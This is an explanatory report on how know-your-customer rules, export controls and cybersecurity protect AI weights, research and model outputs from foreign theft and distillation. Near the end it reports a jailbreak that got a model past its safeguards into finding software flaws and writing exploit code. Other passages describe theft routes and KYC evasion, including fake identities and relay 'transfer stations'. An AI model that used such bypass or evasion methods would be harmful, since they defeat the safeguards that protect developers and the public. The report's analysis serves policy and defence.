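# Know-Your-Customer and Cybersecurity Requirements for AI Developers as Defences Against Theft by Foreign Adversaries

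## What can be stolen from an AI developer, and how

Governments and AI companies use know-your-customer (KYC) checks and cybersecurity duties to keep foreign states from taking advanced AI. KYC checks require a seller to establish who a customer is, who owns it and whether the rules allow its intended use, and then to keep monitoring the customer. The seller may be a chip dealer, a cloud company that rents out computing power, or a developer that charges for access to a model. Cybersecurity duties require developers to protect their models and the research behind them from intruders and from their own staff.

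A small number of private companies build the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) argues that these companies face threats from states that no company can handle alone. The industry leaders, officials and researchers consulted for the paper ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets as the most important priority. Several of the paper's authors work for firms that sell AI security, a conflict of interest they disclose. How much customer checks or cybersecurity can help depends on what the thief is after and how the thief gets to it.

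### Weights, insights and outputs

A developer trains a model by running enormous quantities of data through it and adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer, and a thief avoids the cost of training it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, published by the American research organisation RAND in 2024, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. According to RAND, the thief still needs the computing power to run the model, which it put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and the model's architecture, the structure that designers fix before training begins. The thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights. The thief can then run the copy without the developer's monitoring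 or restrictions and train it further for purposes the developer would refuse.

Model weights are awkward to exfiltrate (copy out of a protected system without permission). A frontier model's weights already filled terabytes in 2024, so moving them is easier to notice than moving a document, and most people who use them at work don't need to read the whole file. A stolen copy also becomes outdated, because the thief gets one generation of the model and still has to build the next.

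Building a new AI model takes algorithmic insights, the methods and design knowledge that make AI systems better. These insights are held in code, documents and people's heads. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's earlier work to cover them. Its examples range from the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, to methods for running a finished model more cheaply. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power a language model needed to reach a given level of performance.

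One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people judge a model's answers and training steers it towards the ones they prefer. An adversary who obtained the technique before its publication could have used it to improve every language model it trained from then on, though it would not have gained a working model. Using the technique requires chips, data and engineers, and a thief without them may have to sell the secret to someone better equipped. Insights are also much easier to transfer than weights. Experts at a RAND workshop thought that an idea as important as the transformer architecture could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Stolen weights can also reveal some of the methods used to produce them.

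A developer that secures its weights and research still reveals something of value each time its model answers a customer. Customers usually reach a model through an API, the interface that carries their requests to the provider's computers and returns the model's outputs. Anyone who records enough outputs can train another model on them, which is called distillation. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) describes this as a student model picking up the capabilities of a stronger teacher. Developers routinely distil their own models into smaller and cheaper versions. "Unauthorised distillation" is distillation that breaks the provider's terms.

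The most useful outputs contain more than answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes prompts that asked its Claude models to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a completed response. A model trained on such text can learn from the reasoning as well as the result. Other prompts had Claude grade answers against a rubric, and a lab can use such grades as the reward signal when it trains a model by trial and error.

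How much an imitator gains this way is in dispute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that it reduces the computing power needed for roughly comparable broad abilities severalfold, but probably less than tenfold, though Epoch calls the evidence patchy. In one of its examples, the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a test drawn from an American mathematics competition. A student model with 32 billion parameters (individual weights) trained on R1's outputs scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. About 4 billion tokens of output are enough to distil R1, a small amount by the standards of the field.

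Nathan Lambert is more sceptical in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, arguing that recorded outputs mainly supply data for an early stage of the work that follows a model's initial training. Lambert says the long process of data filtering and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that comes next accounts for a growing share of the final performance. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, agrees that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point. Beren's company, Zyphra, distils from other models, so Beren is well informed but has a stake in the question, as does Anthropic when it warns about its competitors. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has said that the copyists cannot reproduce the full capabilities of American models and instead sell similar ones at a lower price, according to the Washington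 Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). An imitation is therefore worth less than a stolen copy of the weights, but it is far easier to get.

### Four routes, and the computing power to use what they yield

RAND's 2024 catalogue lists 38 techniques for stealing weights, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 for stealing insights. Distinguishing four routes is enough to decide which requirement stops which theft.

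Network intrusion is the familiar route. The attacker exploits a flaw in software that nobody has updated, or a "zero-day" flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. Other attackers trick an employee out of a password or find a less protected copy of the data. From there the intruder works through the network towards the weights or the research code. Wiretaps and physical break-ins belong in the same category because the same security programme has to deal with them. Some of the equipment is cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

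Insiders already have the access that an intruder would need to gain. A foreign service can bribe or blackmail an employee, or get its own candidate hired. An insider may also reveal secrets unintentionally by saying too much at a conference. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted considered human intelligence, the collection of secrets through people, the most serious threat to insights. Technical controls do little to stop researchers who leave the company from sharing what they remember.

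An attacker can also reach a developer by first compromising its suppliers or data centres. Much AI software uses open-source components, so planting malicious code in one of them is feasible even for fairly weak attackers. Tampering with hardware is harder because it requires physical access or a relationship with a manufacturer, so states are better placed to do it than amateurs. An attacker can also go through a contractor who holds the developer's confidential information.

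Purchased access needs no break-in. The buyer opens an account, pays and records the outputs. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, but resellers do. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, describes intermediaries who generate fake identity documents to get past KYC checks and, when that fails, travel to low-income countries to recruit real people for in-person verification. Others run "transfer stations", relays that hide where a request came from. The market's customers include professors, students, software developers and hobbyists as well as AI companies, so a false identity on an account is weak evidence that its user is distilling a model.

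Renting computing power takes nothing from the AI developer, but a thief needs chips to run stolen weights or to train a model with stolen methods. Epoch AI names cloud rental, alongside smuggling, as a way for Chinese companies to get computing power that export controls keep them from buying. Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation also needs advanced chips. A cloud company that checks its customers cannot undo a theft, but it may be able to limit what the thief does next. Such checks should limit the use of stolen training methods more than the use of stolen weights, since training a frontier model takes far more computing power than running a copy of one.

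| Route | What the thief mainly gets | Effect of customer checks | Effect of guarding weights and research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network intrusion | Weights, code, documents | Little: the intruder need not be a customer | The main defence |
| Insider | Insights; weights if the job gives access | Little: the thief is on the payroll | The main defence, though weak against memory and conversation |
| Compromised supplier or data centre | Weights, code, documents | Little: the developer is the customer here | The main defence, but partly outside the developer's control |
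| Purchased access | Outputs for distillation | The main defence, unless a reseller or false identity hides the buyer | Little: the weights never leave the provider's computers |
| Rented computing power (no theft) | The means to run or build on what someone took | Can refuse or expose the renter; no use against a thief with its own chips | None once the copy is out |

Real attacks do not always fit the table's categories. RAND lists a technique in which a prompt causes the provider's system to execute the attacker's code, so an ordinary customer account can be the first step of an intrusion. Defences overlap too. Systems that scan API traffic for suspicious patterns are security tools, but they also provide the ongoing monitoring that is part of a customer check. Still, the broad division holds. A developer with excellent customer checks but poor security can lose its weights to an intruder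 who never opened an account. If the customer checks are the weak part, a customer can take a great many outputs without access to the weights.

### Three kinds of foreign adversary

"Foreign adversary" covers at least three kinds of actor: a state's intelligence service, a company acting with its government's knowledge, and a company acting alone. They leave different traces, and the quality of the evidence about them varies widely.

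An intelligence service can use all four routes, and the top two classes in RAND's ranking of attackers by resources consist largely of state operations. There is little public evidence about these operations. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and most such intruders stay in a network for years before anyone finds them. Counting the known cases will therefore understate the threat, and nobody outside the intelligence agencies can say by how much. A lack of reported thefts is also poor evidence of whether a developer's defences held.

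The main public evidence of companies acting with state knowledge is a US government assessment. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) as having distilled American models since 2024. The agencies judged that the Chinese government was likely aware of this, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). Awareness does not show that the government directed or funded the distillation. A bill that a House committee advanced in April 2026 would require the US government to document any material help that foreign governments gave to such campaigns, which would be more direct evidence of the state's role. China's embassy in Washington had denied similar accusations earlier in the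 year, TechRadar reported.

Where a company acts alone, or where nothing shows otherwise, the evidence comes mostly from the provider's own records. Anthropic traced accounts to particular Chinese labs through internet addresses and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior staff. Such records can show which company was behind an account, but not what officials in Beijing knew or what the company did with the outputs. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the public record does not yet show how central distillation is to any one lab's development.

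The kind of adversary also affects which defences can work. Sanctions can hurt a company by cutting it off from foreign customers and suppliers. An intelligence service is much less vulnerable to them, and it can pass what it steals to a company that took no part in the theft.

### What "effective" could mean

A requirement might prevent a theft, delay it, make it more expensive or reveal it, and people who say a defence works may mean any of these.

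Prevention is the most demanding standard, and few specialists promise it. RAND grades protection by the class of attacker that a system "can likely thwart". The highest grade covers top-priority operations by the most capable states, and for this grade RAND says only that a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of them.

Delay is useful when what is stolen loses value quickly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that some insights confer an advantage for only weeks, while others may stay valuable for years. A defence that holds for six months could be all a developer needs to protect the first kind, but nearly worthless for the second. Copying also takes time even without obstacles. Epoch AI points out that a company that understood a rival's new method on the day of release would still have to do its own training run, which might take three months.

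Raising the cost of theft should work best against a company that weighs expense against profit. Just Security doubts that private defences alone can deter Chinese labs, which gain a great deal from distillation and pay little for it, and calls for government penalties to make it less worthwhile. Cost estimates can mislead when the attacker is a state. The estimated cost of breaking into a system usually includes developing the tools, but RAND notes that state services build such tools once and reuse them many times, so each further attack costs them far less than the estimate.

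Detection is the easiest of the four to document, and its value depends on how early it happens. Anthropic caught one distillation campaign while it was still running, before the company behind it had released the model it was training. A provider that finds a campaign at that stage can close the accounts and warn other developers, though resellers replace closed accounts with new ones. The provider cannot take back outputs the buyer has already saved, just as a developer cannot take back weights an intruder has copied.

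## Customer checks in banking, chip exports and cloud computing

KYC checks began in banking as a defence against money laundering and terrorist financing. The United States has since applied parts of the method to AI chip exports and, in November 2026, to the rental of chips abroad. Banks have used KYC for decades, so their record is the best guide to how well it might work elsewhere.

### The parts of a KYC programme

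*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) adapts US banks' legal duties to check their customers for companies that rent out computing power. These duties could apply, for example, when an unfamiliar company asks a cloud provider for several thousand AI chips.

The provider first identifies the customer by collecting the company's name, proof of incorporation, registered address and tax number, along with the names of its directors and senior managers. Its staff then check these details against government registries at home and abroad. If a registry accepts filings without investigating them, this check won't catch false information that the company filed there.

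Next the provider looks for the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the customer. The US Treasury defines them as anyone who exercises substantial control over a company or owns or controls at least 25% of it. The percentage test alone is easy to evade, since five partners with 20% each would all fall below it. The control test is a better defence against people who plan to hide, but it is harder to apply because control can rest on a private agreement that does not appear in any register.

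Screening means comparing all these names with government lists. The best known in this field is the Entity List of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. American firms need a licence to supply anyone on the list. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes that chip exporters also search other lists, including the Treasury's sanctions lists and the Commerce Department's list of military end users. Software can do most of the screening cheaply, but it finds only adversaries the government has already named.

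Customers who look risky get a closer examination. The warning signs Egan and Heim suggest include a board with significant ties to a country of concern, money from an unclear source, and large flows of data to or from such a country.

Once the account is open, the provider watches for a sudden increase in the chips a customer rents, or for usage that looks like training when the customer said it would only run a finished model. It also reports high-risk customers to the government and keeps records, including records of the customers it turned away, so that investigators can reconstruct what happened.

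### The record in banking

According to Egan and Heim, US regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's requirement that banks report large transactions between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985. Banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so people who wanted to avoid attention split larger sums across several days or accounts, a practice called structuring. Congress later made structuring a crime in itself.

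Penalties therefore change what banks file, but it is much harder to find out whether the filings stop criminals. One of the few real experiments on identity checks tested firms that set up companies for clients and have similar duties to banks. In *Global Shell Games* (2012), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers who wanted an anonymous shell company, one that exists on paper and conceals its owner. They sent more than 7,400 emails to about 3,700 firms in over 180 countries and varied the wording at random. They wrote as ordinary customers in some emails, hinted at corruption or terrorist financing in others, and offered extra money to avoid the paperwork in others.

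Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification and 22% asked for no identity documents at all. Firms in tax havens followed the international standard more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Telling firms about the rules did not make them more likely to comply, and offering them a premium made them less likely to ask for documents. Because the researchers assigned the emails at random, they could attribute differences in the replies to the wording. Some firms that did not ask for documents in their replies might still have done so before completing a sale.

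The experiment matters for chips and cloud accounts because the buyer may be a company obtained in this way. The seller can then do its own check properly and still end up with a name that can't be traced to a real person. Egan and Heim hoped that a new federal register of beneficial owners, due to start in January 2024, would reduce this risk, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from the register.

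Ronald Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering*, estimated that the anti-money-laundering system intercepts less than 0.1% of criminal funds, and that complying with its rules costs more than a hundred times what the authorities recover. The percentage could be badly off because nobody knows how much criminal money there is, but even if the true share were ten times higher, it would still be below 1%. A better objection is that recoveries don't measure deterrence, since they don't show when launderers give up or have to pay middlemen more.

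Egan and Heim cite an industry estimate that financial institutions spent $274.1 billion worldwide on financial crime compliance in 2022, $40.7 billion of it in the United States. The 2024 federal budget allocated $229 million to FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that enforces the American rules.

In some ways, computing power should be easier to police than money. A bank has to find a few suspicious payments among a huge number of ordinary ones, whereas a cloud company has few customers who need thousands of connected chips, and its sales staff usually negotiate with them in person. A cloud company can also cut off a customer at any time, while a chip exporter cannot take back chips it has already shipped.

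Foreign states are harder to catch than money launderers, though, because an intelligence service can issue real passports in false names and set up companies that do real business, while a money launderer has to buy or forge an identity. Banks also have international support that cloud companies lack. The Financial Action Task Force sets common standards and names the countries that fall short of them, and the Egmont Group connects 166 national financial intelligence units. A low detection rate may also be more harmful for computing power than for banking, because a state that wants to train one powerful model may need to obtain only one large cluster undetected.

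### From bank accounts to cloud accounts

On 19 January 2021, the day before leaving office, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies verify and record the identity of their foreign customers. The order was aimed at hackers who rent American servers to disguise where an attack comes from, and access to AI chips became a concern only later.

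Egan and Heim proposed in 2023 that cloud providers check their customers as a form of AI oversight. All customers would face light checks, and full Know-Your-Customer checks would apply only to those who used about as much computing power as it took to train the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4. A provider can calculate this without looking at a customer's data, because it already bills by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours into total operations. It would set alerts at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold, and would end access at 100% if the customer had not passed the full checks. Egan and Heim expected most customers to be far below or far above the threshold, and only a handful to face the full checks.

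They opposed a general ban on renting to Chinese companies. In their view, a ban would take business from American cloud companies and push China towards its own chips, while renting lets the provider see how much a customer uses and cut off access. Only companies on the Entity List would need a licence to go above the threshold.

Egan and Heim acknowledged that a provider cannot easily tell what a customer is doing with the chips, and that some providers sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to see. A customer could also split a large project among several providers, the equivalent of structuring in banking. To detect that, providers would have to share information about their customers, which American antitrust law may restrict.

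In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry out the 2021 order. American cloud companies, and the foreign firms that resell their services, would have had to identify every foreign customer and its beneficial owners. They would have collected information including names, addresses, means of payment and the IP addresses from which the customer connected. American customers would have been exempt, so providers would first have had to determine which customers were foreign.

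The proposal would also have required providers to tell the Commerce Department when a foreign customer's transaction could result in the training of a large AI model capable of aiding malicious cyber activity. This requirement came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The department left the technical definition of such models for later, though the order had set an interim threshold of 10^26 operations. The department had not finalized the rule when Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked Biden's order, which removed the basis for the training reports.

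### Checks by Chinese chip buyers

The next American KYC requirement gave the job of checking to companies in China. Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumed that it would refuse any licence to export advanced AI chips there. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026) replaced this presumption with case-by-case review for chips below two limits. The first is a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000. TPP, the measure of computing power in US export rules, is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. The second limit is on the speed of the chip's memory. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X fall below both.

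To qualify, the exporter must submit a description of the Chinese buyer's KYC procedures to BIS. The procedures must keep military and intelligence users, and companies on the Entity List, from using the chips remotely. The exporter must also list every intended remote user located in, or with its ultimate parent company in, China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela. An American laboratory tests a sample of the chips before they leave, and total exports of a product to China may not exceed half of its American sales, measured by computing power.

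Only the laboratory test produces evidence that doesn't depend on the buyer. The rest of the check relies on a Chinese data centre's promise not to serve the Chinese military and on an American exporter that earns money from the sale. BIS reserves the right to confirm the certifications by any method it considers appropriate, but doing so inside China would be difficult without help from the Chinese authorities.

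Under the rule, a buyer that rents out its chips needs BIS's approval to pass on model weights trained on those chips to anyone not named in the licence application. This limits who can benefit from models that customers train on the exported chips, but it does not protect American model weights.

### The November 2026 rule on remote computing

The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS had held since January 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, because the hardware stays where it is. A Chinese company could therefore rent restricted American chips in a third country, even if it had no licence to import them.

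The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, narrows this gap. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the US government's official term for AI, under a recent executive order.)

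The rule requires anyone who ships or transfers advanced chips to get a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that directly or indirectly gives certain companies a "significant" amount of computing power. BIS decides each application on its merits. The rule does not treat rental itself as an export. The restrictions concern overseas data centres, so a Chinese company that rents from a data centre inside the United States appears to fall outside them.

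The rule covers a customer if it or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in Macau or a country in Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. China, including Hong Kong, is one of them. The rule therefore covers both a Beijing company that rents in its own name and that company's subsidiary in Singapore. A company with several Chinese investors but no Chinese parent is not obviously covered. However, the rule requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in those countries, so a careful seller should at least find out about the investors.

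"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. The manufacturers' published speeds give the number of chips that it takes to cross this line.

| Chip | Operations per second (trillions) | Bit length | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 989 | 16 | 15,824 | 759 |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | 16 | 20,912 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 | 8 | 36,000 | 334 |

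The number of chips needed to reach the threshold will keep falling as chips get faster, unless BIS raises it. BIS counts the computing capacity available at any one time, whereas Egan and Heim proposed counting all the operations a customer had used. Under the BIS threshold, a customer could rent 700 H200s for two years and stay below it, but renting 800 for a week would exceed it.

To make splitting harder, BIS counts "linked data centres" together. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing from another law firm, Morrison Foerster, describes these as facilities that share resources, balance their workloads and replicate data as a single unit. Unconnected data centres count separately, so a Chinese developer could apparently rent several hundred chips from each of a number of independent operators. Chips split this way would be less useful for training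 a large model, which works best on a single tightly connected cluster, but they could still run many copies of a finished model, which needs no such connection.

The condition still applies after the chips are sold. An operator that bought its chips for permitted customers needs a licence if it later starts providing more than the threshold to Chinese companies, even if it had no part in the original export. Operators that were doing this before the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". This threat should work best on operators that want to keep buying American chips. Morrison Foerster describes some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier deployments as contestable, so the rule may face challenges.

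BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or posts to show people, because it reasons that they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption brings back the problem that Egan and Heim identified, because an operator that cannot see its customer's work has to rely on what the customer says. The size and layout of a cluster, and how its use varies over time, offer some clues. But a company that runs a large shopping site and also develops language models could legitimately rent thousands of chips for its recommender system, then use some of them for its language models.

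The same rule requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). BIS also repealed the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on exports of model weights.

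None of this protects the weights of an American model, but the threshold can be used to estimate how much the rule would hinder a thief after the theft. Avellar and Grunewald calculate the work a customer's chips have done by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed actually used and the time they run. At an assumed 40% of peak speed, 758 H200s, just under the threshold, would perform about 3 × 10^17 operations per second. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations, the interim threshold in Biden's order, would take more than ten years. The rule is therefore a real obstacle to anyone who has stolen training methods and wants to use them to build a frontier model on rented chips at a single site.

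This limit is a much smaller obstacle to someone who has stolen weights. The 758 H200s available without a licence have 141 gigabytes of memory each, or about 107 terabytes in total, which is enough for many copies of a model whose weights fill a few terabytes. Such a cluster could serve many users.

Distillation needs even less compute. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. At that rate, this cluster could train a student model with 32 billion parameters in about three quarters of an hour, using one pass through the 4 billion tokens that Epoch AI considers enough to distil DeepSeek-R1. The threshold would therefore not stop basic distillation, though large campaigns that add reinforcement learning need far more compute.

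### How buyers get past ownership checks

All of these rules depend on the seller finding out who is really buying. One difficulty is that chips can be resold several times. Nvidia sells some chips directly and others through companies that build servers, which may sell to a few large distributors. The distributors supply a worldwide network of small resellers. A seller that asks its own customer the right questions may still never deal with the companies that customer sells to. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what a reseller does unless they have "knowledge" that it intends to divert the chips. BIS interprets the word broadly. A seller that sees a warning sign must ask questions, and it must not "self-blind", for instance by telling its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing what the chips are for.

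A company can come under suspicion years before the government puts it on a restricted list. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, was long one of Nvidia's larger customers. *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026) reports that US agencies noticed suspicious activity in 2024 and began to investigate whether the company had sent restricted chips to China. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records, and the next month Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own "no sell" list. The Commerce Department did not add Megaspeed and six apparent affiliates in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the Entity List until late November 2026. *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that four government departments had wanted the listing for months.

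Nobody has proved the suspicions in court. No charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia had been reported as of 11 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). Whatever the criminal inquiry finds, a seller that checked Megaspeed's name against the Entity List at any time in the two years after the investigation began would have found no match. Nvidia's own ban came 17 months before the listing but a month after investigators asked for records, so it is weak evidence that ordinary customer checks had revealed a problem.

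The law left a gap for overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies. BIS already required a licence to ship advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever the company was. But even if a seller identified the parent and refused the sale, the subsidiary could legally rent the same type of chip from someone else's data centre. The November rule addresses this, at least above the threshold. It also gives Chinese companies a new reason to hide their ownership of a subsidiary, since a subsidiary known to be Chinese-owned now loses access to large rented clusters as well as to purchases.

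Customer checks also depend on the honesty of the people who carry them out. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Super Micro, an American server manufacturer, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. One was an executive and another a senior employee. According to the indictment, as Avellar and Grunewald summarise it, the scheme used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, to replace equipment already shipped to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. If the allegations are true, a stricter customer questionnaire would have achieved little, because some of the seller's own staff were part of the scheme.

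In a September 2026 paper, Avellar and Grunewald assess how much the checks could improve within about a year. Exporters now mostly collect documents. In high-risk cases, Avellar and Grunewald would have them trace beneficial owners and shareholdings, use specialised software to search corporate filings for links to restricted companies, and sign a standard statement for BIS that they had resolved every warning sign. Independent auditors could then confirm that exporters had done this.

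They rate these enhanced checks "Medium" for effectiveness, which in their scheme means that a sophisticated actor can find a way round them. They give audits of the checks the same rating. They rate comparing a customer's stated use of the chips with its line of business "Low", since an evader can buy or create a company in a plausible business. The ratings are the judgement of two specialists and do not come from tests, but they take into account well-resourced, state-linked buyers as well as commercial smugglers. "Medium" is therefore a fair indication of how well the two expect the checks to work against foreign adversaries. Another weakness is that the software can find only the connections that are in its database.

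Avellar and Grunewald describe enhanced KYC as a screen before export, so even a perfect check cannot monitor the chips afterwards. They give "High" ratings only to methods that check the chips themselves. Inspectors can visit a data centre, although the Super Micro case suggests that they should switch the servers on as well as read the labels. BIS could also require an owner, at short notice, to send particular chips to a nearby US embassy. These methods require staff, and BIS is short of money and works with outdated technology. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the bureau for fiscal year 2027, which Avellar and Grunewald think would not fully close the gap.

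A cheaper method uses the cryptographic key built into each advanced chip. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a message and times the signed reply, and the delay sets an upper limit on how far away the chip can be. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost less than $1 million to develop and the servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year to run. Nvidia is developing a version. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill that would require location checks for exported AI chips. The method works only when a chip is installed and connected, so it would not detect chips that smugglers diverted on the way to the data centre.

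## Identity checks for access to AI models

A company that sells access to a model can cut off a customer at any time, as a cloud company can, and it also receives every request. But most of its customers never speak to a salesperson. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that checks on model access have to deal with a high volume of small requests, many of them from software.

### What a provider can find out about a customer

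A provider can run checks when a customer opens an account, when the customer asks for a more capable model, and for as long as the account stays open.

| Check | Usual moment | What the provider learns | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number, payment card, internet address | Opening the account | Roughly where the user appears to be | A relay or a borrowed card hides the real location |
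| Government identity document | Before access to certain models | The name of one person | Someone else may use the account afterwards |
| Company registration | Before a business contract | That the company exists | It may be a shell |
| Ownership | Before a contract, or after a warning sign | Whether a parent company is in a barred country | Owners can hide behind nominees or private agreements |
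| Stated purpose | On applying for a restricted model | What the customer intends, by its own account | The customer may lie |
| Pattern of requests | Throughout | What the account is used for | The user may spread the work over many accounts |

A password and a code sent to a phone show that a user controls an account, but the provider may not know who the user is. Checking an identity document adds a name, and full KYC, as banks practise it, also covers the beneficial owner, the purpose of the account and continued monitoring. A student who opens an account with a genuine passport and then hands the account to a foreign company would pass the document check, and only the additional KYC steps offer much chance of detecting this.

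Even full KYC on a business customer may not identify the people who use the model. A software firm can build a model into its own product, and the provider receives requests from people it has never dealt with. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide for companies, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), warns that requests can also come from internal tools and autonomous agents, which may switch to the newest model automatically.

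Ansari rates twenty ways of governing a model in use, including monitoring and access controls, and finds that commercial providers already run the underlying technology for fifteen. But Ansari considers them ready only for users of low to medium capability, a group that does not include intelligence services, and only if the company serving the model cooperates. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, although a second rater scored seven of the twenty, agreeing exactly on five and differing by one point on the other two.

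### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ask for

The large American providers have adopted parts of KYC at different times and for different products. In April 2025 OpenAI introduced a "Verified Organization" status for developers who wanted to use certain advanced models through its API. A representative of the organisation had to submit a government identity document, and each document could verify only one organisation every 90 days, which slows the registration of accounts in bulk. The document identifies a person but does not by itself show who owns the organisation.

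Until September 2025, Chinese groups could use Claude through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. Anthropic then tightened its terms to bar companies controlled from China and the other countries where it does not sell, including any company more than 50% owned by firms based there. As with the 25% test in banking, an investor can get around the 50% threshold by holding slightly less or using a nominee.

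Google lists the countries and territories where developers may use the API for its Gemini models, and mainland China is not on the list. Access under a regional list depends on the user's location, so the list would not by itself exclude a Chinese company's office in Singapore.

These checks all apply to general access. For cybersecurity, providers have added vetted tiers that give approved customers abilities the ordinary product blocks. A request to find flaws in software looks much the same whether the user wants to repair it or break into it, so the provider needs to know who is asking. In February 2026, OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme in which individuals verify their identity and companies apply on behalf of their teams. Anthropic was already letting some users in 2025 use models without its classifiers, the smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests and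 answers.

A vetted tier has few members, so the provider can investigate each one thoroughly. It also reduces the number of accounts that could be used to distil the least restricted version of a model. But each approved organisation becomes a target, because an intruder in its network may be able to use the model under its name.

### The directive of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government tried to restrict access to two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, by the nationality of their users. Anthropic had released both on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak,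 a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one.

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (quoted in News Times, *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, 2026). The export rules define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident of the United States, or any company incorporated elsewhere. The order therefore covered foreign persons living in America, including those employed by Anthropic.

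Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), written by lawyers who represented one of Anthropic's customers against the government. The company could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

The government said it was concerned about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It did not accuse anyone of stealing the weights or distilling the models. Karen Freifeld of Reuters, who saw the letter, reported that Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk of use by, or diversion to, military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern.

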